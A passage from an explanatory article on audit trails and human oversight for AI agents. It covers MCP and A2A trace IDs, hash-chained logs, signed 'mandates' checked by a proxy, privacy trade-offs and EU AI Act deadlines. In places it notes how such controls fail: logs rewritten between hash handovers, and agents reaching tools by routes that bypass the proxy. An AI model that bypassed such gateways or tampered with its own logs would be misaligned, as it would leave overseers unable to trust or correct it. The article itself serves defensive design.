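In A2A, the same information travels in HTTP headers. The A2A project's 2025 advice for enterprises is that clients and servers should pass it on and log Task identifiers. The reviewing agent's software therefore has to copy the trace ID from the A2A header into the metadata of its own MCP calls, or the trace stops at the review firm.

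A trace ID helps an investigator find related entries, but a matching ID doesn't prove that two operations belong together, because any caller can write any value in the field. Engineers often keep only a sample of their traces and delete them after a few weeks, which is fine for finding slow servers but would leave gaps in an audit trail. A third metadata field, `baggage`, can carry further details from system to system. A company should not put the analyst's name there if the next system belongs to another firm.

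For A2A, Ghumare recommends recording operations under their Task and context identifiers from the start, because developers otherwise instrument each layer separately. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional addition called `ResponseTrace`, a structured log of the steps an agent took. The review firm could use it to report that it had passed the draft on, but the log would still be the firm's own account of its work.

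The company has to create its own record of approvals, with the trace ID in it, because none of this provides one. MCP doesn't require an approval record, and a paused A2A Task shows only that an agent asked for authorization.

### Criticism and later standards work

In May 2026, the NSA criticized MCP for leaving audit requirements to each implementer. It reported that many implementations kept no logs or recorded only minimal operational data. The agency wants logs that let investigators follow a sequence of actions across sessions and help detect repeated or malformed requests and failed authorizations. It also noted that some implementations have no way to codify users' approvals.

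The NSA was writing about the November 2025 revision. The July revision makes it easier to connect log entries, but it still doesn't specify what an audit record must contain. Duraphe, writing after July, welcomes the new central control over which systems an agent may reach but criticizes the lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is right about logging but only partly right about tracing, because MCP now has a common, optional way to carry trace identifiers.

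The Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap of March 2026 listed audit trails first among the problems that enterprises run into, but no working group existed to deal with them. An updated roadmap, announced about five months later, included agent identity and delegation among its five priorities, but the announcement did not mention audit trails. Better identities would improve the record of whose authority an agent acted on, but not the record of what the approver saw.

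An IETF draft on enterprise requirements for A2A says that companies need to trace agents' entire interaction history for compliance and audits. It does not yet define a log format that developers could implement.

PROV-DM, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, already provides a vocabulary for such records. It describes things, activities and the parties responsible, with relations such as `wasDerivedFrom` and `actedOnBehalfOf`. The trail could record that `summary-7` was derived from the draft and that the report agent acted on behalf of the analyst. Surapani and colleagues consider PROV-DM the most mature option but warn that a job with dozens of calls and thousands of documents produces a graph that is slow to search. They suggest recording the full history of high-risk actions and a summary of the rest.

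### A chain that reveals changes

An ordinary log is a file that its administrator can edit. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Software computes each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, $\parallel$ means that the software joins the two, and $H$ is a hash function. Suppose the mail server made a mistake and sent the summary to Bob as well. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the chain might be:

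| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The analyst approves sending `a7f2` to Alice | `0000` | `91c4` |
| 2 | The mail server sends `a7f2` to Alice and Bob | `91c4` | `3e07` |
| 3 | The mail provider confirms delivery | `3e07` | `d85b` |

If someone now deletes "and Bob" from record 2, an auditor who recomputes that record's hash gets `6f12`, which doesn't match the `3e07` stored in record 3. Removing record 2 entirely would cause a similar mismatch.

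But an administrator who controls the whole log can change record 2 and then recompute every later hash. The new chain is internally consistent but no longer ends in `d85b`. The company therefore has to regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service or the review firm, so that an auditor can later compare that copy with the log.

Until the next such handover, an administrator can rewrite the records added since the last one, or delete them and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. More frequent handovers reduce this risk but use more resources.

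### Signed mandates

A protected log can prove that a rule allowed the call, but not that anyone with authority chose the rule. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes combining the log with signed authorizations called mandates. The name comes from the contract in Italian civil law by which one person acts for another. A mandate is a machine-readable document signed by a person or an organization. It specifies the agent, the tools it may use, the limits on their arguments, how long the mandate is valid and whether the agent may delegate.

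For the report, the analyst could sign a mandate with these grants:

| Tool | Limits | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| `read_record` | The 12 approved records | Automatic |
| `file_report` | Folder `partner-reports` | Automatic |
| `send_summary` | Recipient is Alice; one call | A person must confirm |

Mandato's proxy sits between the host and the MCP servers and handles each call as follows:

1. It verifies the signatures and checks that the mandate is still valid and that nobody has revoked it. If its list of revocations is too old, it refuses the call.
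2. It compares the tool and the arguments with the grants. No language model takes part in the decision.
3. It permits the call, refuses it, or holds it for a person, who sees the relevant clause of the mandate beside the actual call.
4. It adds the decision to a hash chain, along with the version of the mandate and the result of each check.

The proxy periodically computes one hash for a batch of records and sends it to an outside service, which timestamps it. Racioppi plans to use "qualified" timestamps from providers that meet the standards of the EU's eIDAS regulation. EU law presumes that data with such a timestamp is intact, so anyone who disputes the log would have to argue against that presumption.

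A person can also ratify an action that the proxy refused or held. The proxy then adds a signed record without changing the earlier one, so an investigator can tell whether the approval came before or after the action.

The mandate's limits apply only to a call's arguments, so the company would still need an approval tied to a hash of the text. Racioppi also lets a mandate depend on the MCP session in which a call arrives. Because the July revision removed sessions, the proxy would need to check that condition on each request.

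Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results. The evaluation plan sets targets that the system could fail:

- In 95% of calls that need no confirmation, the proxy should add no more than 5% of the median time that a tool takes to run.
- Every call that reaches a server should have a log record, even if the proxy restarts or the decision service fails.
- An outside auditor should be able to check a million records on ordinary hardware, though the plan sets no time limit.
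- In pilot use, Racioppi will measure how long people take to confirm calls and how often they abandon the request.

Hash chains and timestamps are well-established methods, so the open questions concern the rest of the design. Complete records are the hardest target to guarantee, because they depend on the MCP servers accepting connections only from the proxy and on the agent having no route that bypasses it. Racioppi also acknowledges that courts have not yet tested the claim that a mandate is a legal act of delegation.

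### An unaltered record can still be wrong

A hash chain proves that a record has not changed since its hash was recorded, but not that the record was accurate. If a faulty mail server leaves a recipient out of its log entry, the chain preserves the error. If the approval service stores a different prompt from the one the approver saw, its signature makes the wrong version look more convincing.

A log can also be accurate but incomplete, since it may omit calls that bypassed the gateway. An investigator who finds one message to Alice and an unbroken chain can conclude that nobody removed a record from that log, but can't rule out that the agent also uploaded the full report elsewhere.

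Comparing independent records can expose some of these faults. The company could ask its mail provider for a list of all messages from the agent's account and match each one to an approval. This would reveal a message sent to Bob without approval, regardless of what the mail server had logged. The hash of the draft in the company's log should also match the hash in the review firm's log. These comparisons can't reveal an event missing from both records, but such an omission is less likely if different people run the two systems.

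Signatures have a similar limit. According to Surapani and colleagues, existing methods can prove that the holder of a key signed something, but not that a person understood and intended the effect. Proving that would require a record of how a general request became one particular call, and a language model's reasoning leaves no cryptographic record of that. They argue that more cryptography will not solve this. The gap is smaller when a person approves the exact operation, as the analyst does here, rather than only a goal, but the signature still can't show that the analyst read the text.

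### Detailed logs and private data

The most useful log for an investigator is also the most dangerous to keep, because it may contain the user's request, personal data from the records, the text of the summary and details of the credentials. An intruder who gets into the log can read this information without access to the systems it describes.

The NSA's advice to log exact parameters is also in tension with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to limit personal data to what they need. But the same regulation requires companies to be able to demonstrate their compliance, which they can hardly do without records.

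Mandato's answer is to replace sensitive values in the log with hash commitments. In the usual form of this technique, the company takes a value such as Alice's address, adds a long random string, and puts only the hash of the two in the log:

$$c = H(\text{value} \parallel \text{random string})$$

It stores the value and the random string elsewhere, under stricter access rules. If a dispute arises, it gives both to the auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the log. Addresses are easy to guess, so without the random string, anyone with the log could hash a list of likely addresses and find Alice's.

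This also lets the company destroy the value and the random string at the end of the retention period without breaking the hash chain. After that, nobody can establish from the log who received the message, so before setting the deletion date, the company has to decide how long a dispute remains likely.

Commitments work less well for the monitoring the NSA recommends, because security staff can't search hashes for suspicious recipients. For the report, the company might keep tool names, times and outcomes readable, encrypt the addresses and the stored prompt, and let an investigator decrypt them only for a stated case. Surapani and colleagues list encryption of selected fields, access limited by purpose, and retention rules among the options. They think logs that several companies must combine need more specific rules.

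### When EU law requires logs and oversight

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has binding rules on logging and human oversight. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime so that others can trace how they operated. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor these systems, intervene and interrupt them. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and the companies that use such systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. In the example, the company would not have to keep the third firm's log, because it does not control it.

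These rules don't yet apply. The original date for most high-risk uses was August 2, 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, sets new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment or education | December 2, 2027 |
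| Safety components of regulated products, and AI systems that are such products (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This will matter a lot for agents, because companies often replace the underlying model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

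Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, so being an agent does not by itself make it high-risk. The July regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies, but that list only helps define what conformity assessment bodies may assess. An agent that prepares a revenue report for a partner would probably not be high-risk, but the same agent probably would be if it ranked job applicants and sent Alice a shortlist.

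As Surapani and colleagues explain, Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would look at how the provider presents the system. If its marketing and instructions describe an agent as suitable for all kinds of work and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications. If the provider does exclude hiring but a company uses the agent for it anyway, that company may take on the provider's duties.

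Under the draft, a system remains high-risk even if a person is involved, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, so an approval prompt helps a system comply with the rules but doesn't exempt it from them. Secure Privacy reports that the draft also treats agentic components as one system if they combine to influence a high-risk decision, so splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid high-risk status either.

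The guidelines are not binding, even in their final form. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

Surapani and colleagues stress that the Act requires results but does not specify the technology. It does not require a hash chain, a signed mandate or an approval prompt for every call. Racioppi argues that Mandato's records would help a company demonstrate compliance with Articles 12 and 14, but describes the comparison with those articles as indicative, not legal advice. A log that proves the analyst clicked "yes" would be weak evidence of effective oversight, because people often approve harmful actions.

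### Binding rules and official advice

Much of what governments have published about agents is advice:

| Document | Status | What it adds on logs or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic event logs; human oversight |
| GDPR | Binding now, wherever it covers the personal data involved | Proof of compliance; limits on the data a company may keep |
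| Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding | When a system counts as high-risk |
| NSA guidance on MCP, May 2026 | Advice | Which details of each call to log |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, April 2026 | Advice | General guidance on securing agents |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Advice | Traceability and auditability |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and concept paper on agents | Advice | Audit as part of risk management; gaps in current systems |

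The NSA's document covers MCP. For the security of agents in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it attributes to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Neither document creates a legal duty by itself, but a customer can make the advice binding by writing it into a contract with another company. In the running example, that may be the only way for the company to get the review firm's logs.

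Singapore's framework lists traceability and auditability as requirements, according to Surapani and colleagues, who classify it as soft law and say it gives little technical detail. A company that follows it would have to choose its log fields and retention periods itself.

NIST, the US standards institute, has come closest to addressing the technical problem. In a concept paper, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence observes that companies did not build their audit systems for work that passes between several agents. Surapani and colleagues report that the center also identifies the integrity of audit trails as a gap and calls for logs that agents cannot tamper with. In the example of the report to Alice, the report agent should therefore have no credential that lets it edit or delete log entries about its own calls.
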